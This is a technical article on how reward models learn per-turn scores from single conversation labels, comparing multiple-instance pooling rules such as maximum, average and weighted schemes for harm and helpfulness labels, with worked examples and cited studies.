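# Pooling assumptions in reward models that learn turn scores from conversation labels

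## Learning turn scores from one label per conversation

A reward model scores the output of another AI system, usually a language model, to estimate how people would judge that output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit the reward model to human judgements and then train the language model to earn higher scores. People often give a single judgement of a whole conversation, called a conversation label. For example, a shopper rates a customer-service chat when it ends, a safety reviewer marks a transcript as harmful, or a rater picks the better of two transcripts.

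Training usually needs a score for every turn, where a turn is one reply by the assistant. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) worked with 1,656 recorded conversations that lasted 31 minutes on average. Each came with an overall rating of how positive the participant had felt, but no human judgements of individual utterances. Collecting such judgements for conversations this long is expensive, and hardly anyone does it at scale.

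The reward model scores each turn, and a pooling function combines the scores into a predicted label for the conversation. Training compares this prediction with the label a person gave. Because the turn scores are trained only to make the pooled prediction match that label, their meaning depends on the pooling function. If one developer's pooling function uses the worst turn's score and another's uses the average score, their models will learn different turn scores from the same labels.

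Suppose an assistant replies five times in a conversation about cleaning a bathroom. It greets the user, asks what the tiles are made of, suggests mixing two products that together give off a toxic gas, explains how to scrub the grout, and says goodbye. A reviewer marks the conversation harmful. Partway through training, the reward model gives the five turns harm probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. The pooling function combines these into one probability that the conversation is harmful. It also determines whether training on the reviewer's label raises only the third score or all five.

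Developers can get a score for each turn without a pooling function. The simplest way is to copy the conversation's score to every turn. The training method in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) does this when it has only a reward for the whole dialogue. In the bathroom conversation, the greeting would then get the same low score as the toxic mixture. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a frozen language model reads the transcript and splits the session's one feedback signal among the turns, and a small reward model learns to reproduce the split. Unlike a pooling function, which is an explicit formula that people can debate, this method leaves the rule for combining turns implicit in the language model, where nobody can read it.

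### Multiple-instance learning

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) illustrated this statistical problem with a locksmith in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*. Each member of an office staff has a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The locksmith wants to work out what shape a key must have to open that door, but the staff give him their whole key chains without identifying the right key, and he has no access to the door.

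Their real subject was drug design. A molecule can take many shapes because its bonds rotate, and it has the desired effect if one of those shapes fits a binding site on a larger molecule. A test shows whether the molecule is active but not which shape was responsible. In their notation, f(m) = 1 if at least one shape of molecule m has g = 1, and f(m) = 0 otherwise. Here f is the observed test result, and the learner has to use it to recover g, the hidden result for a single shape.

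They tested three kinds of algorithm on two small data sets, of 92 and 102 molecules, which human judges had classed by whether they smelled of musk. One kind in effect treated every shape of a musk molecule as producing the smell, and it did much worse than the two that tried to find the shape responsible. The best algorithm predicted 89% of cases correctly. Copying a conversation's label to every turn makes the same assumption as the algorithm that did worst.

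The molecule is now a "bag" in the field's vocabulary and its shapes are "instances". Multiple-instance learning means learning to score instances when only bags carry labels. For a reward model, conversations are the bags and turns the instances. Song, Bing and colleagues (2019), in *Using Customer Service Dialogues for Satisfaction Analysis with Context-Assisted Multiple Instance Learning*, applied the idea to service chats from a large Chinese e-commerce platform. Their model predicts whether each customer utterance is positive, neutral or negative, then pools these predictions into an overall verdict of well satisfied, met or unsatisfied. Only the customer's star rating enters the training. (They score the customer's utterances and not the assistant's, so their scores measure reactions to the service.)

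### Families of assumption

The rule that a molecule is active if at least one of its shapes is active fits musk, but it fails for many other kinds of bag. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, give an example with photographs. One patch of falling water is enough to identify a waterfall, but a beach needs both sand and water, because sand alone could be desert and water alone could be open ocean. Their review collects the rules that researchers had been using, often without stating them. The main rules are listed below, each with a conversation label it might suit.

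| Assumption | Rule | A label that might fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Positive if at least one instance is positive | "Harmful", where one dangerous reply is enough |
| Presence-based | Positive if every required kind of instance occurs at least once | "Harmful", where one turn lists the materials and another gives the procedure |
| Threshold-based | Positive if each required kind occurs at least a set number of times | "Frustrating", where one evasive reply is tolerable and three are not |
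| Count-based | As above, with an upper limit as well | "Satisfied", where one or two clarifying questions help and six annoy |
| Collective | Probability of positive = the plain average of the instance probabilities | An overall rating to which all turns contribute equally |
| Weighted collective | Probability of positive = a weighted average, with a positive weight for each instance | An overall rating in which the main answer matters more than the greeting |

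Each of the first four rules contains the previous one as a special case. The collective assumption instead treats the bag, as Foulds and Frank describe it, as a sample from a population specific to that bag. The label depends on the population's average, and the instances are only the observed part of the population. Applied to dialogue, this would mean that the five replies are a sample of how the assistant behaves with this user, and that the rater judges that behaviour in general. This is a reasonable account of some ratings, but it fits the bathroom conversation poorly, because the reviewer objected to one particular sentence.

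A plain average cannot represent the standard assumption, because the harmless instances always dilute the harmful one. The weighted average can come very close to it by giving harmful instances large weights and the rest weights near zero. The later survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) uses only two broad assumptions, standard and collective, and most disputes about dialogue are also about which of these two to use.

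*A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) puts all such rules into one framework. Each instance has a hidden label, and a known function combines these labels into the group's label. The function is the maximum in multiple-instance learning and the share of each class in learning from proportions. The framework assumes that the group label depends on the instances only through their hidden labels, and that each hidden label depends only on its own instance. Conversations may not meet either condition. A rater may mark a conversation down for being long or repetitive even though no single turn is at fault, and whether a reply is good usually depends on what came before it.

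### Which label is the positive one

The table switches between harm and satisfaction, which matters because, as Foulds and Frank warn, swapping the positive and negative labels changes the standard assumption. A safety reviewer plausibly calls a conversation harmful if at least one turn is harmful, but few raters call a conversation good just because one turn is good, no matter how bad the others are.

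The safe convention is to let positive mean harmful throughout. If p is a turn's harm probability and q = 1 − p is its quality score, then the highest p in a conversation equals one minus the lowest q. Taking the maximum over harm is therefore equivalent to taking the minimum over quality, and papers that seem to differ on which to take may be using the same rule with opposite signs. In the neighbouring field of scoring step-by-step mathematical reasoning, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar convention, in which positive means erroneous and one wrong step makes the whole chain wrong.

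The asymmetry also affects how much information a label gives about individual turns. Dietterich and colleagues point out that an inactive molecule has no shape that binds. Similarly, under the standard assumption, a harmless label means that all five turns of a conversation are harmless. If the label is harmful, at least one turn is harmful, but we can't tell which turns or how many. A data set with many harmful conversations and few harmless ones therefore contains less information about turns than its size suggests.

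### Pooling scores or pooling representations

A neural network turns each reply into a representation, a list of numbers that encodes its content, and computes a score from it. Pooling can happen before or after scoring, and *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) distinguishes the two designs. In the instance-level approach, the network scores every instance and the pooling function combines the scores. In the embedding-level approach, the pooling function combines the representations into one representation of the bag, which a classifier then scores.

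Only the instance-level design yields turn scores directly. In the other, the classifier produces one number for the conversation and no number for any turn. One could feed it a single turn's representation after training, but in general nothing guarantees a sensible answer, since the classifier has only ever worked on blends. There is an exception when the blend is a plain average and the classifier is linear up to its final squashing function. The average of the representations h₁, …, hₙ then gives

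w · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · hₙ + b)]/n

so each turn has its own term w · hₜ + b, and the two designs coincide. One non-linear layer in the classifier is enough to break this.

Developers still have a reason to prefer the embedding-level design. Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends it for predicting bag labels, on the grounds that an instance classifier trained without instance labels may learn poorly and pass its errors on to the bag prediction. Their own model pools representations with learned attention weights, which they use as a stand-in for instance scores. But a weight measures how much a turn contributed to the pooled representation, not whether the turn was harmful. Either design can use attention weights. Song and colleagues use them to average predictions for single utterances, so their model does produce a score for each utterance.

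### Two losses, and how the gradient reaches a turn

Take a conversation with n turns, harm probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and a pooled harm probability P. Let y be 1 if the reviewer marked it harmful and 0 if not. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy between label and prediction:

L = −[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

The loss is large when a prediction is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right. Jia and colleagues train with this loss, Ilse and colleagues use the equivalent likelihood, and Song and colleagues use a three-class version.

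When the label is a preference between two conversations, there is no single P to compare with it. Each conversation instead gets a pooled quality score S, and the model turns the difference into a probability with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the rater preferred conversation A to conversation B, the loss is

L = −log σ( S(A) − S(B) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two conversations' scores. If those scores are a maximum or an average, adding the same constant to every turn score in both conversations doesn't change the loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so the turn scores can rank turns, but a score of zero doesn't separate good turns from bad ones. When the label is a numerical rating, the natural choice is a squared error, which Lee and colleagues apply to the difference between the rating and the sum of the turn scores.

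Training changes the network's parameters, θ, in the direction that lowers the loss. For the harm label, the chain rule of calculus splits that direction into parts:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂P × Σₜ ( ∂P/∂pₜ × ∂pₜ/∂θ )

The factor outside the sum is the same for every turn. It equals −1/P for a harmful conversation and 1/(1 − P) for a harmless one, so it sets the direction and the overall strength of the push. The last factor describes how the network's parameters affect the score of turn t, which is a matter of the network and the text. Between them stands ∂P/∂pₜ, the rate at which the pooled prediction moves when the score of turn t moves, and this depends on the pooling function. If it is zero for some turn, the conversation label has no influence through that turn's score, however harmful or harmless the turn is. A turn's share of these rates is its credit:

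creditₜ = |∂P/∂pₜ| / Σₛ |∂P/∂pₛ|

In the bathroom conversation, a pooling function that gives all the credit to the third turn trains the model on one sentence about mixing chemicals. If the function instead gives every turn equal credit, it also trains the model equally on the greeting, the question about tiles, the scrubbing advice and the goodbye.

With the maximum or the average, the pooled prediction never falls when a turn score rises, so ∂P/∂pₜ in the formula is never negative. A harmful label therefore never directly lowers a turn's score, even if the turn is innocent. It can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The greeting's score can come back down only through harmless conversations that contain similar greetings. Preferences have the same effect with the signs reversed. They push every turn of the losing conversation that receives credit towards lower quality, including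 the good turns.

Credit can also shift during training. For some pooling functions, ∂P/∂pₜ depends on the current scores, so a turn with a high score receives more credit, which raises its score further. Jia and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because assigning credit requires knowing which step is wrong, which is what the model is supposed to learn. A turn that scores higher than the others early in training may be harmful, or its score may be an accident of initialization.

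### Right label, wrong turn

A model that accurately predicts the conversation label may still fail at localization, the task of finding the turns responsible for that label.

Swapping the third and fifth of the five scores in the bathroom conversation would give the toxic mixture 0.05 and the goodbye 0.60. A pooling function that depends only on the scores and not on their order, such as the maximum or the average, would still return the same prediction. The loss on this conversation would also be the same, so its label alone gives no basis for preferring the correct scores.

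Assistants say goodbye in thousands of harmless conversations, so scoring a goodbye at 0.60 would raise the loss in all of them. The rest of the data corrects the scores of common phrases in this way, but not the score of a harmless turn that appears only in harmful conversations, such as an apology for the dangerous advice just given. Jia and colleagues therefore require a ceiling on how much more often any group of negative instances occurs in positive bags than in negative ones. Under that ceiling and the standard assumption, they prove that the expected loss under a smoothed maximum has its only minimum at the correct instance labels, provided the smoothed maximum is close enough to the true one. The theorem concerns the expected loss, so it doesn't guarantee correct labels on a finite data set. It is still a reason to check dialogue data for harmless turns that are much more common in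 harmful conversations, which are likely to include apologies, refusals and corrections.

The same paper gives a clear example of localization failing in practice, though in mathematical reasoning rather than dialogue. Each instance is a prefix of the solution, running from its start through a given step. With max pooling, the model soon gave meaningful predictions only at the final prefix and a trivial value at all earlier ones. The final prefix contains the entire solution, so it was sufficient by itself for predicting the label. A dialogue reward model that reads the conversation so far before scoring each turn could likewise learn to give meaningful scores only at the final turn.

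Lee and colleagues offer evidence from conversations. Their best fit to the ratings had a squared error of 172.2, about 30% below the 245.5 from always guessing the mean rating. Yet the average turn score when the listener's face showed positive feeling differed from the average at other moments by only 0.007, against a human reference figure of 0.087. When they added the facial signal to the training, the difference rose to 0.063 and the error rose slightly, to 176.9. A model trained on faces alone showed a difference of 0.256, but its error was 1,546, far worse than guessing the mean.

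So the model that predicted the ratings best had turn scores that barely tracked listeners' reactions, while the one that tracked reactions most closely of these predicted the ratings very poorly. How much this proves is open to doubt, because a smile is a rough measure of an utterance's quality, and the models that did better on this measure had trained on it. The differences are also in raw units, which makes scores with a small spread look worse than they are, and each model had a single training run. Still, anyone choosing among these models by their fit to the ratings would have learned very little about their turn scores.

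Older work on multiple-instance learning supports this. Ilse and colleagues cite findings that such methods have low accuracy on instances and tend to disagree about them. But they also cite a finding that models which identify the key instances tend to predict bag labels better. So good localization may well help prediction, even if accurate prediction is not evidence of good localization. Foulds and Frank note that methods which disregard the standard assumption have predicted labels competitively even on the musk data, where that assumption is most likely to be true, so accuracy on bag labels did not show which assumption was right.

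Checking turn scores directly requires turn labels, if only for testing. Song and colleagues had the utterances in their data annotated for sentiment but didn't use those annotations in training. Their larger set has 10,000 dialogues and 123,242 customer utterances, of which 97,380 are neutral. A model that labeled every utterance neutral would be right 79% of the time but would never identify when a customer lost patience. Harmful turns are probably even rarer in most chat logs, so plain accuracy over turns is also a poor measure of how well a model locates them.

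## Harm labels: when one bad turn makes the conversation bad

Safety reviewers usually ask whether an assistant broke a rule, and good replies afterwards don't undo a breach. If the assistant in the bathroom conversation suggests the toxic mixture and then gives five flawless replies, the suggestion is still in the transcript, and the user may already have acted on it. The standard assumption matches this way of judging, and so does taking the maximum of the turn scores, since an extra turn can raise the maximum but can't lower it.

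### Rules for flagging a conversation

*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly applies the rule that one bad turn makes the conversation bad. It tests chatbots against simulated hostile users, and its main measure is the share of "conversations that contain at least one harmful turn". A conversation still counts as harmful if the assistant retracts its dangerous advice two turns later. GPT-4o judges the transcripts, and three in-house safety experts agreed closely with its verdicts (Cohen's kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level).

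Guidelines for human annotators contain similar rules, but "any" often refers to something other than turns. Raters for the *DICES Dataset* (2023) answer several questions about a conversation, on unfair bias, misinformation and other problems, and a yes to any of the safety questions marks the conversation as unsafe. However, they assess only the last turn, which the interface highlights. A model that applied the standard assumption to these labels could attribute the harm to an earlier turn that nobody had judged. In *ProsocialDialog* (2022), three annotators label each dialogue context, and a single vote for "Needs Intervention" decides the outcome, so "any" refers to annotators rather than turns.

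There is better evidence that people apply the rule to turns. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) started with 100 safe synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns. They used GPT-4o to rewrite one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity, leaving the other turns unchanged. Five raters judged a sample of 100 altered and 60 safe dialogues without knowing which turn might have changed. The average rater flagged 97.2% of the altered dialogues and 15.3% of the safe ones, so a single bad turn was almost always enough to get a dialogue flagged. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the procedure may have led raters to read harm into the safe dialogues.

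Some projects collect turn labels directly, so they don't need a pooling function. Under the instructions for *LaMDA* (2022), a dialogue model from Google, workers were to provoke the chatbot and press a thumbs-down button whenever a reply was unsafe. They were to stop after five exchanges if an unsafe reply had appeared by then, and otherwise continue for up to ten. Reducing such data to conversation labels would leave most of the short conversations labeled harmful, and a model could learn to predict the label from length alone.

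### What each label implies about the turns

For a five-turn conversation, a safe label leaves only one possible assignment of turn labels, while a harmful label leaves 31.

The results of Jindal and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what this costs. They found harm in 5.7% of conversations with a limit of five turns. If every turn has the same independent chance r of being harmful, a conversation of n turns contains harm with probability

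1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If conversations have n = 5 turns and 5.7% of them are flagged as harmful, the chance r that any one turn is harmful is about 1.2%. A turn in a flagged conversation then has an r / 5.7% chance of being harmful, or about 20%. Copying the harmful label to all five turns would therefore mislabel about four of them, while copying a safe conversation's label to its turns would mislabel none.

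The same formula predicts harm in 6.8% of conversations at six turns and 7.9% at seven. Jindal and colleagues measured 6.7% and 7.9%. They call the rise with length concerning and suggest that longer conversations either allow subtler attacks that exploit the accumulated context or simply give models more opportunities to fail. More opportunities to fail would be enough to explain the aggregate rise, but this explanation fits the individual model families less well. Harm in the Phi-3 models rose from 6.6% to 11.5%, above the 9.1% the formula predicts, while harm in GPT-4o rose from 5.5% to only 6.2%, below the predicted 7.6%. The GPT-4o figures come from only about 300 conversations at each length, so chance could explain that gap.

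*Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety data set, derives labels for the assistant's responses from annotators' judgments of whole dialogues. If the majority voted safe, the response inherits that label. If the majority voted unsafe, a jury of language models examines the response separately, because the user's message may have caused the verdict and the response may be a refusal. A reward model that scores only assistant turns has the same problem. Unless the reviewers judged only the assistant, some conversations labeled harmful contain no harmful assistant turn, and training with max pooling will still raise the harm score of an assistant turn in each of them.

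### Harm spread over several turns

Suppose one turn lists the materials for something dangerous and another gives the procedure, and a reviewer would object only to the combination. Conversation A contains both turns, B only the materials and C only the procedure. The reviewer flags A and passes B and C. Let p₁ and p₂ be the harm probabilities of the two turns, and let all other turns score zero. With max pooling, the total loss on the three conversations is

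L = −log max(p₁, p₂) − log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₂)

The loss is lowest when one turn's probability of being harmful is ½ and the other's is 0. The data don't determine which turn gets the ½, so it goes to whichever one happened to score higher early in training.

The presence-based assumption fits these labels, because both kinds of turn must occur. The model then needs two scores per turn: aₜ for the probability that turn t supplies the materials, and bₜ for the probability that it supplies the procedure. The pooled prediction is

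P = maxₜ aₜ × maxₜ bₜ

This can fit all three conversations exactly, but the developer has to decide in advance how many kinds of ingredient there are. A turn also no longer has its own harm probability, because the materials are harmful only if the procedure appears too.

Designers of safety filters now create such conversations deliberately. *UniGuard* (2026) generates training dialogues with a prompt that specifies several levels of difficulty. At one level the final reply should settle the label, at another the reader should need at least two or three turns of context, and at a third the label should "depend on the full conversation trajectory". Because these are specifications for synthetic data, they show that researchers take this kind of harm seriously, but they don't show how often it occurs in real chats.

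### Harm that depends on context

"I completely agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather and harmful after a slur. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) presents a data set of replies whose safety depends on context, and agreement with toxic statements is one of its categories. Annotators judged each reply in context and, in a separate round, saw it alone to confirm that it looked safe.

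A model that reads only the reply must give the same text the same score wherever it appears. One could treat the user's messages as instances too and use the presence-based assumption, which would label a conversation harmful only if it contained both a toxic message and an agreement. But that rule ignores order and would flag a conversation in which the user says something hateful, the assistant objects, and the assistant later agrees with the user about the weather.

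It is better to keep the standard assumption and change what counts as an instance. If the model scores each reply together with everything before it, the instance is a prefix, and "at least one harmful instance" is again a reasonable rule. Prefixes also meet Wei and colleagues' condition that each hidden label depends only on its own instance. They help with the divided instructions too, because the prefix that ends with the second ingredient contains both. This approach attributes the harm entirely to the turn that completes it, which may suit a turn reward because the assistant could still have declined at that point. The drawback is that the model may give a meaningful score only to the final prefix, a problem Jia and colleagues encountered in mathematical reasoning.

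### Minor faults that add up

A reviewer may let one condescending remark pass and flag a conversation that contains four. If the faults are about equally serious, the threshold-based assumption describes this directly. If they differ in severity, the natural rule gives each turn a severity sₜ and flags the conversation when

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ > b

where b is the reviewer's tolerance. This is close to the collective assumption, in that every turn contributes, but it adds the contributions instead of averaging them.

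Safe labels are much less informative under this rule, because they guarantee only that the total stays within b, not that each turn is harmless. A developer who keeps the standard assumption will train the model to score a condescending remark near zero when it occurs alone, but to raise the score of one such remark in the conversation that has four.

The value of b depends on the reviewers and their instructions. Ivry and Watanabe's raters flagged dialogues with a single unsafe turn 90% of the time when the turn was at the mildest level, 96% of the time at the next level, and every time at the three highest levels. Each level had only 20 dialogues, and the raters knew they were looking for unsafe content. Every altered dialogue had exactly one unsafe turn, so the study doesn't show how several mild faults combine.

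### Missed harm

Reviewers also sometimes miss a harmful turn and label the conversation safe. Under the standard assumption, that turn then counts as harmless. Max pooling makes the error worse because training lowers the highest score in the conversation, which in a reasonably good model belongs to the harmful turn.

None of the rules listed earlier solves this, because the rule itself is right and the label is wrong. What the model needs is an allowance for error. If reviewers miss a share m of harmful conversations and wrongly flag a share f of harmless ones, the probability of a recorded harmful label is

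P′ = f + (1 − m − f) P

and training can compare the label with P′ instead of P. Take a harmful turn that the model correctly scores at 0.99, in a conversation that the reviewer passed as safe. Without the correction, the loss is 4.6. With m = 0.1 and f = 0 it is 2.2, and it can never exceed 2.3 however confident the model becomes. The developer can estimate m and f by having experts review a sample again. A single m is crude, though, since the raters above missed 10% of the mildest cases and none of the severe ones.

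False flags may be the bigger problem in practice. Suppose 5.7% of conversations are harmful, as in the five-turn tests of Jindal and colleagues, and one reviewer has the error rates that Ivry and Watanabe measured. The reviewer would correctly flag about 55 of 1,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 144, so roughly 70% of the flagged conversations would contain no harmful turn. This calculation combines two very different studies, and ordinary moderators are probably less suspicious than raters in an experiment about unsafe speech. But when harm is rare, even a modest false-positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

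Error rates therefore depend on how a project combines its annotators' votes. If three raters each had a 15.3% false-flag rate and erred independently, a majority vote would wrongly flag 6% of harmless conversations, while a rule that flags a conversation on a single vote would wrongly flag 39%. For the mildest harms, the majority vote would miss about 3% and the one-vote rule 0.1%. Real raters tend to make mistakes on the same conversations, so the actual differences between the two rules would be smaller.

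An automatic judge's verdict can also depend on where the harmful turn occurs. Ivry and Watanabe tested language models as judges and measured how far an unsafe turn lowered a dialogue's safety score. A Llama model that read transcripts was the most sensitive, with a drop of 0.457 at the severity level it detected least well. But its drop differed by 0.310 on average between dialogues with the unsafe turn at the start and dialogues with it at the end. Qwen2-Audio, also reading transcripts, was far more consistent, with a difference of 0.029, but only half as sensitive. The standard assumption is that a harmful turn's position doesn't matter. If a judge's verdict depends on position, the harm it misses will be concentrated in certain parts of the conversation, and a reward model trained on its verdicts may learn to overlook harm there.

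### Systems trained on risk labels for whole sequences

Three recent systems learn from risk labels on whole sequences. None takes a plain maximum over steps, and their step scores were not tested against annotated steps.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) trains simulated robots to imitate recorded behaviour while avoiding unsafe behaviour. The training data are 50 runs known to break safety limits and 200 unlabelled runs of mixed quality. Each bag is a set of 128 runs and is positive if it contains at least one good run, the reverse of the convention used here for harm. Even if only 5% of the unlabelled runs were good, a bag of 128 would have a 99.9% chance of containing at least one.

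Despite this framing, the scoring rule is collective. A network gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. The method sums these costs over each run, discounting later steps, and averages the sums over the bag. The loss is the one used for preferences between two conversations, and it trains the network to score the known bad bag higher than the mixed one. A sum suits this data because the good runs also contain unsafe steps. Their average true cost was between 10 and 16, compared with 88 to 325 for the bad runs, so the labels depend on accumulated cost, as with the minor faults above.

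The resulting robots were safer than those from every competing method in four of six tasks. In a fifth task, circling inside a boundary, their excess cost was about eight times that of the best competitor. Burnwal and colleagues removed the true step costs from the training data but did not compare the learned costs with them afterwards. In two tasks, they found that weighting single steps by their learned cost worked about as well as weighting whole runs. This suggests that the step costs are usable, but it would also happen if every step of a bad run had a high cost. They trained on fragments of five or ten steps that inherited the label of the whole run, and in one task single steps worked equally well. The method probably owes much of its success to averaging over 128 fragments rather than to finding the unsafe steps. They name toxic chatbot replies as a possible application but tested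 only robots.

Phone scams are closer to dialogue. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence of fraud may accumulate over many utterances. Its detector scores overlapping ten-second windows of a call and averages the scores ŷᵢ with weights proportional to exp(q ŷᵢ), where q is learned in training. At q = 0 all windows count equally, which is the collective assumption, and as q grows the average approaches the maximum. The labels can therefore move the model towards either assumption.

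On 320 synthetic English test calls, the detector ranked a random scam call above a random legitimate one 99.5% of the time. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average lowered this to 99.4%, not a significant difference. This result would be expected if most windows of a scam call contain some evidence, but both scores are so close to 100% that the test could hardly have shown a difference. The data also contain shortcuts, since an ensemble of models given only the call's duration reached 86%. On a larger Mandarin data set, the full detector classified only 71% of calls correctly. Vo and colleagues had no timestamps for the fraudulent passages, and they state that they have not validated the window scores as a way to locate them.

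Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Live or Lie*, depart furthest from the standard assumption. They look for fraud in live-streaming rooms on Douyin, a Chinese video platform, where a streamer may promote a fake job while planted viewers post comments about how much they have earned. Each action can look harmless alone. Each instance is everything one user does within 100 seconds, and only the room is labeled, as risky or not. The model lets instances influence one another's representations before pooling them, so it can respond to coordination that isn't visible in any single instance. This goes beyond the presence-based assumption, because who acts and when also matter.

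On the June data, the model reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.731, where random guessing would give about 0.09. A simpler network that pools instance scores directly reached 0.691. Removing the part that models relations between instances lowered the full model's score by only 0.012, so much of its advantage may come from other parts. Pooling separate scores directly therefore predicted the label fairly well, even in a setting with deliberate coordination.

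Localization is harder to judge. Qiao and colleagues present attention maps for three fraudulent rooms and recommend such maps as evidence for suspending a stream. The high weights plausibly fall on the streamer and the apparent accomplices, but a high attention weight doesn't mean that an instance is harmful, and we can't tell from three chosen cases how often the highest weight falls on an innocent viewer.

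## Helpfulness labels: why one turn seldom decides

A safety reviewer checks a conversation for rule breaches, while someone rating its helpfulness has to weigh several things, such as whether the assistant solved the problem, how long that took and how irritating it was along the way. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) points out that a record of task success misses a user's dissatisfaction in the middle of a conversation, while an overall rating can include it.

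Some of what a rater weighs depends on more than one turn. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 annotators rated exchanges and whole dialogues from 1 to 5. An exchange that fully meets the user's request earns a 5 if the system got there efficiently, but only a 4 if it took extra turns first, so the same reply can earn either rating. A preference between two conversations records even less detail, because the rater forms an overall impression of each and reports only which was better.

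### Six candidate rules

Let q₁, …, qₙ be the quality scores of the assistant's turns and S the pooled quality score of the conversation. Each rule below is plausible for some conversations.

| Rule | Pooled quality S | A conversation it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n | Language practice, where every reply is another small exercise |
| Late-weighted average | Σₜ wₜqₜ / Σₜ wₜ, where wₜ = γⁿ⁻ᵗ and 0 < γ < 1 | A long debugging session, where early confusion matters less once the advice improves |
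| Worst turn | minₜ qₜ | A tax return, where one wrong figure invalidates the form |
| Best turn | maxₜ qₜ | A search for a half-remembered film title, where the fourth guess is right |
| Last turn | qₙ | Redrafting a cover letter, where the user sends only the final version |
| Peak-and-end | (q_peak + qₙ)/2 | A billing complaint, where the customer remembers one insulting reply and how the call ended |

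The late-weighted average equals the plain average at γ = 1 and approaches the last turn's score as γ falls to zero. The peak-and-end rule comes from psychology. *Does network quality matter?* (2018), a field study of mobile-phone users, describes the peak as the most intense negative experience, so q_peak here is the lowest turn score.

Suppose a user wants a train ticket. In one conversation, the assistant finds a connection, quotes the fare for the wrong day, corrects itself when the user objects, and books the right ticket. The four turns have qualities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. In another conversation, the assistant finds a connection, explains the fares, helps the user choose a seat, and then books a ticket for the wrong day. Those turns have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

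| Rule | Repaired mistake | Wrong ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Late-weighted average (γ = ½) | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Worst turn | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best turn | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Last turn | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Peak-and-end | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Most users would prefer the conversation that ended with the right ticket. A score based on the average, the worst turn or the best turn doesn't depend on the order of the turns, so it can't reproduce that preference. A reward model that uses one of these three rules can fit the preference only by giving turns scores that differ from their true quality.

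### Repaired mistakes and fatal errors

The standard assumption fails on this pair whichever label counts as positive. If unhelpful is the positive label, the assumption becomes the worst-turn rule, which scores the repaired conversation 0.1 even though the user left with the right ticket. If helpful is the positive label, it becomes the best-turn rule, which scores the other conversation 0.9 even though the user has a ticket for the wrong day.

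Unlike a safe label, a high helpfulness rating therefore doesn't clear every turn, because the assistant may have repaired a bad one.

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) provides evidence that people can find a conversation satisfactory despite bad turns. The study used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. For each conversation, five crowd workers rated three of the recommender's replies and then the whole conversation. Of the replies they considered irrelevant, 43% came from conversations they found satisfactory overall. They also marked about half of the conversations as inefficient, meaning that no suggestion had met the user's interest within the first three exchanges, but still found 64% of those satisfactory.

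The same data offer much less support for the claim that one good turn can't save a conversation. Of the relevant replies, 96% came from satisfactory conversations, roughly as expected under the best-turn rule. A conversation about what to watch has succeeded once the user accepts a suggestion, so the rule may be nearly right for this task. But only six of the 40 conversations were clearly unsatisfactory, and the workers disagreed about eight more, so a good reply had few chances to appear in an unsatisfactory conversation.

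There is also a good case for the worst-turn rule in task-oriented conversations where a single error can decide the outcome. A mistake in the flight, hotel or dates can spoil a trip, even if the other three replies are competent and keep the average score high. The rule suits a film search less well, because the user needs only one good suggestion.

Even then, the error ruins the conversation only if nobody corrects it, and the rater has to know about it for it to affect the label. The user with the wrong ticket may give the conversation five stars and discover the wrong date later, at the station. An expert who checks the same four turns against the request would give it one star.

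### How well turn ratings predict the overall rating

To find out which rule people follow, researchers need ratings of both turns and whole conversations. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) collected 1,131 such conversations for *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. Fifty-one users looked for information they actually wanted, and human agents with access to search engines acted as the system. After each conversation, the user rated each turn and then the whole conversation, from 0 to 4.

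The test was to identify the higher-rated of two conversations by the same user, one with an overall rating of 3 or 4 and the other with 2 or less. Choosing the conversation with the higher average turn rating was correct 86.6% of the time. Chu and colleagues then let a turn's weight depend on its position, using a formula that allowed weights to rise, fall, or peak in the middle. This raised accuracy to 87.8%, which was not a significant improvement on their equal-weight baseline. They did not try scoring a conversation by its worst or best turn.

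The average did well, but the test was easy. Users had just rated every turn, so they probably had those ratings in mind when they rated the whole conversation, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. The conversations were also short, averaging 3.15 agent turns for satisfactory ones and 2.62 for unsatisfactory ones, and most rules give similar results with so few turns.

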